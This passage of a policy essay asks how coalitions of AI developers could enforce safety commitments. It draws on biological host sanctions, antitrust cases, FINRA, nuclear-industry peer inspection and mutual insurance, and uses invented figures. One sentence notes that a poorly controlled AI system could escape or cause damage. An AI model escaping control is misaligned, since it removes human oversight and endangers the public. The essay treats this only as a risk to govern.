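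This history suggests an intermediate step for AI. Members of a coalition could offer one another something valuable, such as cheaper computing power, and refuse it to companies that broke their commitments. But the brokers had permission from Congress and supervision from a federal agency. AI developers that made the same agreement privately might face lawsuits.

Government supervision also protects the companies that an association punishes. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought Alpine would probably win its argument that a private body could not drive it out of a regulated business without government review. If SAFA gained similar powers, it would probably need a similar supervisor, which its founders originally wanted.

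Three bills in Congress could provide some of the missing enforcement power. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | How it would check models | Main power or limit |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards and possible limits on the speed of development |
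| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

None of these proposals has become law. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary's power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The MONITOR Act would come closest to FINRA's arrangement, because a developer could not release a model without approval. The act would not by itself make SAFA membership compulsory, and SAFA would gain similar leverage only if the law or the regulator required its certificates for approval.

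### Antitrust law and the problem of effective exclusion

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A group boycott, in which competitors agree not to deal with another company, can break this law. A company that sues successfully can recover three times its losses. Losing access to computing power or customers could cost a leading AI developer billions of dollars, so coalition members would have to take the risk of a lawsuit seriously.

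Expulsion is not automatically illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a purchasing cooperative of about a hundred office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The US Supreme Court held that judges should ordinarily weigh how such an expulsion affects competition. They could condemn it without a full inquiry if the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something firms needed to compete.

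Expelling a developer from a safety coalition is fairly safe legally if it does the developer little harm, but then it deters nobody. If the coalition controls something that developers can't do without, expulsion becomes a strong deterrent and a much greater legal risk. Competitors acting as a group face the most legal suspicion when they have the sort of control over supplies that lets a legume sanction its rhizobia.

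A good motive may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act does not allow competitors to restrict competition on the grounds that competition itself is harmful. An agreement among AI developers to slow down because racing is dangerous looks vulnerable to the same objection. An agreement to run the same safety tests is easier to defend, since the companies can still compete on price, quality and how quickly they pass the tests.

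A boycott may be unlawful even if the excluded company has done something wrong. In the 1930s a guild of American fashion designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941 and held that its boycott would be unlawful even if copying were a legal wrong. AI developers that share warnings about distillation can each enforce their own terms of service, but a similar agreement among them to refuse service to a suspected copier would be legally riskier than exchanging technical information.

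Safety standards can also protect established companies from newcomers. Makers of steel electrical conduit once packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members who voted against approving plastic conduit. The vote mattered because many state and local governments adopted the association's code as law. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to exempt the steel makers' conduct from antitrust law, even though they had followed the association's formal rules.

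An AI standard could exclude newcomers even if no one packed the meeting that adopted it. Suppose certification costs $10 million per model. That is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 10 percent for one that takes in $100 million. The standard might still be justified if the two companies' models were equally dangerous. A coalition could reduce the unfairness by charging fees in proportion to revenue and letting outsiders help write the tests.

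Fair procedures also lower the legal risk. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone connections to two Texas brokerages without giving the brokerages a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court found that this violated antitrust law. An AI coalition would be better protected if it published its rules in advance, let an accused company answer the evidence, and gave the final decision to people who didn't work for that company's rivals.

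Congress could reduce the remaining uncertainty with a safe harbour, a rule that protects specified conduct from liability. Existing laws offer partial models. A 2004 act limits the damages that standard-setting organisations face if they notify the government of their activities, and requires courts to weigh the benefits of their work, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further by exempting companies that exchanged information about cyber threats, but it expressly did not permit boycotts. A law like the 2015 act would help the Forum share warnings, but it wouldn't help it expel anyone from something valuable.

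The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer legal frameworks and protections for sharing information. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers stop certain work together when one of their models fails a test for dangerous capabilities. They saw competition law as an important obstacle. A safe harbour for such a pause would have to cover what companies do after a failed test as well as the information they share.

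Gomez's objection applies especially to a broad exemption, because the largest developers could use it to exclude rivals that threaten their profits. Congress could answer part of the objection by requiring a government agency to review each expulsion and by keeping agreements on prices or customers illegal. The review would take time, which is a drawback if developers release new models every few months.

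### When Anthropic cut off OpenAI

A single company can usually refuse to deal with a competitor without breaking antitrust law, since there is no agreement among rivals. In the summer of 2025, according to Kylie Robison in *Wired*, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude's API, which lets other companies' software use the model. Anthropic accused OpenAI's technical staff of breaking its terms, which forbade customers to use Claude to build competing products or train competing models.

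OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was industry standard. It called the decision disappointing and noted that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic made an exception for performance comparisons and safety evaluations. The two companies published the results of their mutual safety tests a few weeks later, so the dispute evidently did not end their cooperation on safety.

This case resembles a biological sanction in one respect. Anthropic had a strong incentive of its own to act, which a safety coalition usually lacks. It did not want a rival to benefit from its product, and it did not need to persuade other companies to share the cost. But the alleged offence was commercial, and nothing in the case suggests that Anthropic would have dropped a customer for skipping a safety test.

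The penalty was also fairly mild, because OpenAI had capable models of its own and did not depend on Claude the way rhizobia depend on a plant's carbon. A smaller developer that had built its business on Claude would have suffered much more. Such penalties therefore fall hardest on dependent companies, while the leading developers, whose conduct matters most for catastrophic risks, can manage without one another's products.

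The exception for safety testing is worth copying. Anthropic punished a competitor by withholding the commercial benefits of access but still allowed evaluation, so neither company's models became harder to test.

### Penalties short of expulsion

Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that the lasting ones typically used graduated penalties, which start small and increase for more serious or repeated offences. Soybeans similarly appear to sanction a nodule more severely the less nitrogen it fixes. Ostrom's communities were mostly small and local, and their members had to go on living together. AI developers are also few and deal with one another repeatedly, though far more money is at stake.

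A small penalty can deter more than a large one if the coalition is more likely to use it. Let q be the chance that members impose a penalty after an evaluator has found a breach. The earlier condition for keeping a commitment, p × L > c, then becomes

p × q × L > c.

The next table uses invented values and a 50 percent chance of detection (p).

| Penalty | Loss to the member (L) | Chance that the others impose it (q) | Expected loss from a breach (p × q × L) |
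|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion | $100 million | 5% | $2.5 million |
| Six months without commercially useful information | $40 million | 30% | $6 million |
| A published finding that names the company | $20 million | 80% | $8 million |

Here the published finding deters more than three times as much as expulsion, although it harms the company only a fifth as much. These numbers could easily be different. If the public ignored the published finding, it would do the company almost no harm, and the coalition would need another deterrent.

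Mild penalties also do less damage when an evaluator makes a mistake. A coalition can withdraw a false accusation and restore a member's vote, but it may not be able to bring back a company that has left in anger. When the evidence is uncertain, the coalition could first order a further inspection at the member's expense, then impose heavier penalties if the new evidence confirmed the breach.

But none of the expected losses in the table is large enough to enforce a commitment that costs $60 million, the figure used earlier for a delayed model. A coalition could increase the expected loss by having each member deposit money in advance and forfeit it after a serious breach. The coalition would not have to collect money from an unwilling company, but someone independent would have to hold the deposit. If a breach had a 50 percent chance of being detected and detection always led to forfeiture,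 the deposit would have to exceed $120 million. American courts might refuse to enforce the forfeiture if it looked like a punishment and bore no reasonable relation to the harm.

Graduated penalties work badly when the small fines are less than a company saves by breaking the rule. If a delay costs $60 million and the fine for skipping it is $5 million, a developer might pay the fine every time. FINRA avoids this because it can suspend a brokerage that keeps breaking the rules or refuses to pay. A voluntary coalition's final penalty is weaker because a member that finds the penalties too heavy can resign.

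### Keeping an expelled developer under scrutiny

The threat of expulsion can improve a coalition even if nobody leaves, as the comparison of Responsible Care with other industry programmes suggested. But if a coalition actually expelled a leading AI developer, it might lose its right to inspect the company's models and any influence over what the company does next, while the company would keep its chips, staff and customers.

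Defenders of expulsion can answer that keeping a member may do more harm than expelling it. A company that remains a member after breaking a serious commitment can reassure customers and legislators who would otherwise demand regulation. Other members also learn that they can break their own commitments without being expelled. If inspectors already get little useful access to the company, the coalition loses less scrutiny by expelling it.

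The strength of each argument depends on how much the coalition can inspect and whether anyone else would oversee the developer after expulsion. If inspectors have good access and no regulator could replace them, keeping the developer in the coalition is probably better. If expulsion would trigger a government investigation, the developer might come under closer scrutiny. A coalition could arrange this in advance by agreeing to send its evidence to a regulator whenever it expelled a member.

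A coalition could also separate a member's privileges from its duties. A suspended company might lose its vote, its right to advertise its membership, and its access to warnings about commercial threats, but still have to admit inspectors and report accidents. The other members would continue to send it urgent information about dangerous flaws. This would resemble Anthropic's treatment of OpenAI, except that a written agreement would specify which duties continue.

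Such an agreement could require inspections to continue for, say, two years after a company resigned or lost its membership. The Forum already asks members to commit funding for at least three years, so a fixed-term commitment would not be entirely new to them. A company could still break the contract and refuse inspectors. The coalition would then have to sue, and the company might have trained and released several more models before a court ruled.

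## When partners prosper or fail together

A coalition that struggles to fine or expel anyone could still hold together if careless members damaged their own prospects. Some partnerships in nature work this way. Certain fungi live inside grasses and spread only through the grass's seeds, so a fungus that weakens its host leaves fewer descendants even if the grass never reacts to it.

In partner fidelity feedback, partners prosper or fail together. James Bull and William Rice laid the groundwork in *Distinguishing mechanisms for the evolution of co-operation* (1991) by separating partnerships in which two individuals stay together through many exchanges from those in which one individual picks among candidates. Joel Sachs and colleagues developed the idea in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (2004), stressing that helping a partner can make it better able to help in return. The partners must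 stay together long enough for the help to be returned, although Sharp and Foster note that fairly short associations are sometimes enough.

Feedback can be hard to tell from a sanction. When a tree drops a branch that insects have stripped, the ants that should have guarded it lose their home. To find out whether the tree evolved this response to punish ants, we can ask whether it would do the same if no partner ever cheated. A tree that also drops branches after storm damage is probably saving resources.

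Jandér and Herre (2016) define sanctions by their effect rather than their purpose, as any mechanism that reduces the fitness of uncooperative symbionts. That would include the falling branch. Legumes clearly sanction rhizobia by this definition, but biologists have argued since 2010 about whether legumes evolved to punish cheaters.

### The host as an employer

*Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism* (Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues, 2010) treats the host as an employer and the symbiont as an employee. An employer can often see results but not how hard anyone worked. It can still get good work if employees do better when the business does well, or if it threatens to dismiss anyone who slacks, even when dismissing them would cost more than keeping them.

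The second method requires what economists call commitment, which means carrying out a threat even if doing so no longer benefits the one who made it. Suppose a plant uses 6 units of energy (an invented figure) to keep a damaged branch alive.

| Future value of the branch to the plant | A plant that only saves resources | A plant that punishes at a cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Drops it and saves 2 | Drops it and saves 2 |
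| 7 | Keeps it and gains 1 | Drops it and gives up 1 |

The two plants behave differently only in the second row, so an observer cannot tell which kind a plant is by watching it drop a ruined branch.

Weyl and colleagues found in their model that punishment that leaves the punisher worse off was unlikely to evolve from scratch. The table suggests one reason. The first plant to punish would give up 1 unit each time, while the symbionts around it would still be adapted to plants that don't punish. If its punishment did improve the local symbionts over many generations, neighbouring plants would benefit without giving anything up, which is second-order free riding again, this time among plants.

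The original model gave each host a single symbiont. In that model, feedback could stabilise partnerships even if symbionts did not pass from parent to offspring. This matters for legumes, whose seeds carry no rhizobia.

Weyl and colleagues then compared the two explanations with published data on legumes and yuccas, both textbook cases of sanctions, and concluded that feedback fitted the data better. Frederickson said in Harvard Gazette's *I'll get mine, Jack* that a host seems to treat a cheater like any other setback, such as infertile soil.

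### Yucca flowers and surplus nodules

Yucca moth larvae eat some of the seeds in the flower where they hatch, so a moth cheats if she lays too many eggs in a flower or brings it too little pollen. Yuccas tend to drop these flowers, which kills the moth's young. Dropping a pollinated flower also destroys the plant's own seeds, so biologists had interpreted it as punishment.

The yucca may instead be dropping flowers simply because they would produce few seeds, as Denim and Tweed's *What keeps mutualists honest* (2010), written by a yucca biologist, explains. Moths injure the ovules, which become seeds, when they push their egg-laying organ into the flower. Similar injuries make a yucca drop the flower even when it contains no eggs.

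The injury experiments don't quite settle whether yuccas evolved to drop flowers as a way of punishing moths. A plant cannot count eggs, so one that had evolved to punish moths might well use damaged ovules as its cue. A better test would compare yuccas with related plants that have never had such moths. If the relatives drop flowers just as readily after the same injury, moths probably had little to do with the evolution of the response.

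Some moths' young also die for reasons unrelated to the plant's response. In another yucca moth, *Tegeticula cassandra*, more eggs survived when an experimenter kept the air around the flowers humid, but keeping predators away made no apparent difference. So dry air limits the damage these moths do, whether or not they have cheated.

Acacia ants offer a similar case. Trees with ants shed branches that have lost many leaves, but Denim and Tweed reports that trees without ants do too. The ants tend to nest in chambers on the youngest shoots, which plant-eating insects attack most, so ants that neglect to guard the tree are likely to lose their own nests.

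For legumes, the main evidence is that plants shut down nodules when they can get nitrogen more easily from the soil, even though the rhizobia initially keep fixing it. Punishment of cheaters would not explain this, because these rhizobia are still cooperating. Oono and colleagues later saw a similar effect in common beans, where heavy fertiliser shrank even the more efficient strain's nodules.

Later experiments with peas support the same conclusion. Peas cut off a mediocre strain when they have a better one, but spare it when they don't, as would be expected if they were only managing their resources. If they were punishing mediocrity, they would cut the strain off in both cases.

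The disease defences that Chen and colleagues found in penalised nodules fit less neatly. They look like an attack on the bacteria, not just a way to save resources, though they might return whenever a legume stops maintaining a nodule.

### The objection from shared hosts

In *The biological reality of host sanctions and partner fidelity* (2011), Toby Kiers, Ford Denison, Atsushi Kawakita and Edward Allen Herre objected that the original model left out the problem of shared hosts, where each symbiont gets back only part of the benefit it produces.

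They also denied that sanctions have to be costly punishment. They argued that a sanction is an efficient way for a host to distribute resources among partners of different quality, and that the harm to poor partners is a side effect. Third, they complained that Weyl and colleagues had misdescribed the biology of legumes.

In *Reply to Kiers et al*, Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2011) accepted that symbionts share hosts but argued that their model could easily include this. Plants are modular, so they can withdraw resources from one root, shoot or flower while still supplying others. If each module holds one symbiont, feedback reaches the symbiont that caused it. They conceded that this is a problem when symbionts share a module, as when several moths use one yucca flower. If the plant withdraws resources from that flower, well-behaved moths lose out too unless they avoid laying eggs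 alongside cheaters.

Kiers and colleagues and Weyl and colleagues agreed about much of what plants do when it comes to costly punishment. Both groups thought that hosts distribute resources efficiently and that harm to cheaters is a side effect. Kiers and colleagues called this a host sanction. Weyl and colleagues called it partner fidelity feedback and reserved "sanction" for hosts that infer how a symbiont behaved in order to punish it.

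They maintained their position on the biology, pointing out that the soybean experiment in Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues' *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* rests on the assumption that plants cannot sense nitrogen gas. If soybeans can sense it, they might have been responding to the altered air around their roots rather than to bacteria that were not fixing nitrogen.

In 2026, *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* called host sanctions a well-established concept. That is fair if it means that legumes give fewer resources to bacteria that fix less nitrogen. The claim that legumes evolved to punish is much harder to defend, since nobody seems to have observed a plant making itself worse off to harm a cheater.

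Both sides agree that penalties in nature usually benefit whoever imposes them, and for AI developers this matters more than the choice of word. If they are right, biology offers little support for a coalition that relies on members punishing one another even when doing so leaves the punisher worse off.

### Old traits with a new use

In *Rethinking Mutualism Stability* (2013), Megan Frederickson, one of Weyl's co-authors, extended the argument by considering three possible origins of sanctions. The spread of cheaters might have selected for hosts that penalised them. Hosts might have adapted to differences in partner quality that had other causes, such as the environment. Or sanctions might be older than cheating, in which case the partnership was stable from the start.

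After reviewing yuccas, figs and legumes, she doubted that cheaters had driven the evolution of sanctions in any of them, because true cheaters seemed too rare. *Economic game theory mutualism and cooperation* (2011), an earlier review, reached a similar conclusion and called sanctions pre-adaptations, traits that evolved for one purpose and later served another. For example, a plant that could already abandon unproductive roots could also have abandoned unproductive nodules.

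However, the rarity of cheaters is ambiguous evidence, because effective sanctions would also make cheaters rare. And ineffective rhizobia are common in some fields. Frederickson's side can answer that a strain that does little for one host may work well with another, so it isn't necessarily a cheater.

Her account helps with a difficulty in Sharp and Foster's model, in which hosts lost their control over symbionts once that control had made every strain cooperate. A control trait that also served another purpose would survive. For example, a plant would still need to shed damaged flowers even if no moth had cheated for a century.

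Something similar may be true of companies. Safety checks that serve an everyday commercial purpose are likely to last longer, though they may miss dangers that never disrupt everyday business. A bank will keep testing its software for reliability even after several years without an incident, whereas a budget for inspecting AI developers would be vulnerable to cuts.

### Feedback between one plant and one fungus

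The clearest case that feedback is a sufficient safeguard comes from Grasso and colleagues' 2025 paper, *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*. In its model, one plant and one fungus trade for life, without partner choice or most other proposed safeguards.

Both need carbon and phosphorus. The plant gathers carbon well and phosphorus poorly, and the fungus does the reverse. In each of ten steps they gather, exchange and grow, and each grows only as much as its scarcer resource allows. If X is the plant's size and Y the fungus's, their growth in one step is

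plant: the smaller of αX + εY and (1 − γ)X

fungus: the smaller of (1 − ε)Y and βY + γX.

The plant gives away a share γ of its carbon, and the fungus gives away a share ε of its phosphorus. The plant's own ability to gather phosphorus is α, and the fungus's own ability to gather carbon is β. Both organisms start at size 1.

If neither the plant nor the fungus can gather the other's speciality (α and β are zero) and each gives away half of its own, both grow by 50 percent in every step and reach about 58 after ten steps. If the plant cheats by giving only 40 percent, it gains nothing in the first step, because it keeps more carbon than it can use with the phosphorus it has. The fungus, short of carbon, grows by 40 percent instead of 50 and so has less phosphorus to send in the second step. After ten steps, the cheating plant has reached only about 43.

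The researchers let trading strategies evolve for up to 2,000 generations under 231 combinations of α and β. Stable mutualism evolved in 66 percent of them. In others, one partner became a parasite or a population died out. A plant with α = 1 can gather all the phosphorus it needs, so any carbon it gives away is wasted. As in Mohseni's point about leverage, mutualism lasts only while each partner needs the other.

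These results depend on the strong assumptions that neither partner can leave, store resources, change its strategy during its life or trade with another partner. Real plants and fungi usually have many partners, so a fungus that gives one plant too little may live on carbon from another.

Sharp and Foster's model shows how sharing a host weakens the tie. It gives a symbiont's return from the host as

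Rbx + (1 − R)b̄x,

where b is the symbiont's own helpfulness, b̄ is the average helpfulness of the symbionts, x is how strongly help benefits the host, and R is the relatedness of symbionts in the same host. Only the first term depends on what the symbiont itself does. With n unrelated strains in equal parts, R is roughly 1/n, which gives the b/n of the earlier formula.

In the model in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Nitrogen Fixation in the Legume–Rhizobia Symbiosis*, nitrogen fixation fails to evolve when its benefit is weak relative to its cost and reaches its maximum when the benefit is strong. When this feedback is of intermediate strength, bacteria can evolve to fix only some nitrogen, or cooperators and cheaters can coexist.

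### How closely AI developers' fortunes are tied

AI developers affect one another's fortunes mainly through other people's reactions, whereas the plant and the fungus feed each other. If one company's model caused a disaster, legislators might restrict every company's models, and customers might stop trusting AI in general.

Walter Blacconiere and Dennis Patten found in 1994 that the share prices of other American chemical companies fell after the Bhopal disaster, although the plant belonged to Union Carbide. Companies that had disclosed more about their environmental records lost less. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and Andrew King found that accidents at one chemical firm also hurt others, and that this effect weakened after the industry set up its Responsible Care programme. But the programme seems to have protected its members' reputations without making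 them cleaner.

An accident can also harm one company without harming its competitors. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service the following year. Waymo, its main competitor, kept its permits and expanded. Because regulators could tell the two companies apart, Waymo could still benefit from being careful after Cruise failed.

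Whether shared losses deter a careless developer depends on what it gains in the meantime. Suppose four developers split a market equally. One cuts corners on safety, which lets it take $1 billion of business from each rival, $3 billion in all, but raises the chance of a major accident by 2 percentage points. An accident would cost each of the four $100 billion in lost trust and new restrictions.

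The careless developer expects to lose 2 percent of $100 billion, or $2 billion, which leaves it $1 billion ahead. Each rival loses $1 billion in business and expects another $2 billion in damage. If all four cut corners, none gains business, the chance of an accident rises by about 8 percentage points, and each expects to lose about $8 billion.

An accident here costs the industry $400 billion in total. In the next table, that total stays the same and only the share paid by the developer that caused the accident changes.

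| Share of the loss that falls on the careless developer | Its expected loss | Its net result from cutting corners |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (all suffer equally) | $2 billion | $1 billion gain |
| 50% | $4 billion | $1 billion loss |
| 75% | $6 billion | $3 billion loss |
| 100% | $8 billion | $5 billion loss |

Cutting corners on safety stops being profitable once the careless developer bears more than 37.5 percent of the damage, and deterrence is weakest when all the developers share the damage equally. If cutting corners brought in $10 billion, even having to bear all the damage would not deter a developer.

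A common threat can still favour cooperation if it hits cheaters harder. *Parasites may help stabilize cooperative relationships* makes this argument for mutualisms whose partners share an enemy. Fungus-growing ants, for instance, depend on gardens that a parasitic mould can destroy, and a colony that neglects its garden is more exposed to the mould. Thieves and hackers pose this sort of threat to AI developers. A company with weak security is more likely to have its models stolen, so it has a selfish reason to protect them. It has much less selfish reason to prevent harm that would fall on strangers or the whole industry.

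Shared losses do give rivals a reason to intervene. In the example, each of the other three developers would pay up to $3 billion to stop the careless one, but they would still have to find out what it was doing and agree on who should act.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

Developers have also tied their conduct together through their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. These frameworks allow for the possibility that rivals will be less careful. Companies revise them often, so the date of each version matters.

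| Framework | What depends on rivals | Stated conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | The safeguards it requires for a dangerous capability | OpenAI must confirm that a rival has released such a system without comparable safeguards, judge that adjusting its own would not meaningfully raise overall risk, say so publicly, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | The stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry | Anthropic separates these from the steps it will take whatever others do, and makes delay depend partly on whether it is leading the race |
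| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Adoption of the framework's protocols | Adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |

Anthropic's earlier policy had a clause much like OpenAI's. Under it, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

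The reasoning is stronger for some risks than for others. If a rival's model will already help anyone build a biological weapon, an attacker can use that model, so safeguards on a second one prevent less harm. With loss of control, however, each careless developer adds to the danger, because a second poorly controlled system can escape or cause damage whatever the first one does.

A clause of this kind could deter a rival. In the example, a developer that cut corners gained $1 billion because the others stayed careful. If they all loosened their safeguards at once, that developer would gain no business and expect to lose $8 billion, so if it foresaw this, it would have no reason to cut corners.

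But if deterrence fails, the clause spreads the damage. The industry's expected loss from accidents is $8 billion with one careless developer and $32 billion with four. The clause therefore reduces the expected loss only if it cuts the chance of a first defection by more than three quarters, for example from 40 percent to below 10 percent.

OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival makes the clause easier to justify. If each of the three followers adds only half as much risk as the first defector, the industry's expected loss is $20 billion. The clause is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of defection from 40 percent to below 16 percent.

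None of the three frameworks seems well designed for deterrence. A threat works best when a rival knows what will trigger it and what will follow, but the frameworks mostly describe what a company might do. A rival that wants a lead may also doubt that its competitors would notice in time. The developers presumably wrote the clauses to avoid being bound by rules that others ignore, which is a reasonable aim but different from deterrence.

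A company under commercial pressure may also be too quick to conclude, wrongly, that a competitor has lowered its standards. If it then lowers its own, the competitor has real evidence of a defection and can do the same. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation guards against this, provided that someone other than OpenAI can check the confirmation. People in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment already tended to follow an opponent's unsafe choice with one of their own, even without a clause permitting it.

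Developers could agree to a clause that penalizes defection without adding to the danger. If one of them dropped its safeguards, the others would keep their own in place but publish the evidence, stop sharing commercially useful information with the defector and ask regulators to intervene. Anthropic's earlier promise to press the government came closest to this.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. But a company that loosens its safeguards under a clause in its framework is arguably still complying with that framework. The law also lets companies change their frameworks if they publish the change and their reasons.

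### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear power is the strongest human example of an industry whose members came to police one another because an accident at one could hurt them all. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The reactor belonged to one utility, but the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had other reactors of similar design shut down for changes and paused the licensing of new reactors. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors over the following years, though slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates were probably at least as important as the accident in those decisions.

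The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. The title of Joseph Rees's standard account, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), comes from the view within the industry that an accident at any plant could ruin every company.

INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities, and it spends about two weeks watching how people operate and maintain the reactor. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5, with 1 the best. It has shown the grades to the utilities' chief executives at an annual meeting, so the head of a badly run utility has had to sit among peers who knew its grades.

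INPO keeps the grades from the public. This makes plant staff more willing to talk about their mistakes, but it also means that people who live near a reactor cannot see its peer ratings. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that the regulator could withhold INPO reports it had received voluntarily.

Embarrassment was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the government regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility's board a scathing assessment, and the utility's chairman and president soon left. Peer pressure got much of its strength from the regulator's power to close the plant.

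Insurance also ties the utilities together financially. They own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires all reactor operators to help pay if an accident anywhere in the country causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers. Each can owe roughly $160 million per reactor for a single accident.

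Safety did improve, with unplanned emergency shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Regulation, equipment and training changed over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Its inspections also missed a serious problem at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the top of the reactor vessel.

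AI developers have only parts of this arrangement.

| Feature | Nuclear power | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| A shared fate | Three Mile Island affected the whole industry | Plausible, but no accident has yet had a comparable effect |
| Inspection by peers | Regular visits to every plant | One published exchange of model tests, in 2025, and separate visits by outside evaluators |
| Grades shown to chief executives | Annual, for every plant | None announced |
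| Insurance tied to inspection | A mutual insurer that requires membership | No industry-wide equivalent |
| A regulator behind the inspectors | Can shut down a plant | The EU can fine developers, while the main US bills have not passed |
| Competition between members | Slight when INPO began | Intense |

The last row may matter most. In 1979 most American utilities had a regional monopoly, so a careless one could not take customers from a careful one. In the earlier example, that would reduce the $3 billion gain to almost zero, so a careless utility would lose money even if all utilities shared the losses equally. Utilities could also show one another their methods without losing business. INPO has survived even though some nuclear plants have competed in electricity markets since the 1990s. This suggests that such a body can outlast a monopoly, but it does not show that fierce rivals could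 have founded one.

A reactor is also easier to inspect than an AI developer. Engineers broadly agree on what a well-run plant looks like, and a plant changes slowly between visits. A developer may train and release several models in two years, using methods its inspectors have never seen.

Frederickson told The Varsity (*Nature's checks and balances*, 2010) that the obvious difference between people and other species is that people have an external system to police them. INPO's and FINRA's members had such a system from the start. A coalition of AI developers that copied INPO's visits and grades but had no regulator behind it would be copying only the weaker part of the arrangement.

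Insurance might be the easiest part to adapt, because it can make a careless company pay before anything goes wrong. Suppose the four developers in the example had to belong to a mutual insurer that charged more for poor inspection grades. A surcharge above $1 billion a year would wipe out the careless developer's profit without the others having to vote to expel it. The others would have a reason to charge it, since they would share the cost of an accident. But developers can currently operate without such a policy, and the one whose practices most justified a high premium would be the first to decline it. American reactor operators, by contrast, are required by federal law to carry liability cover.
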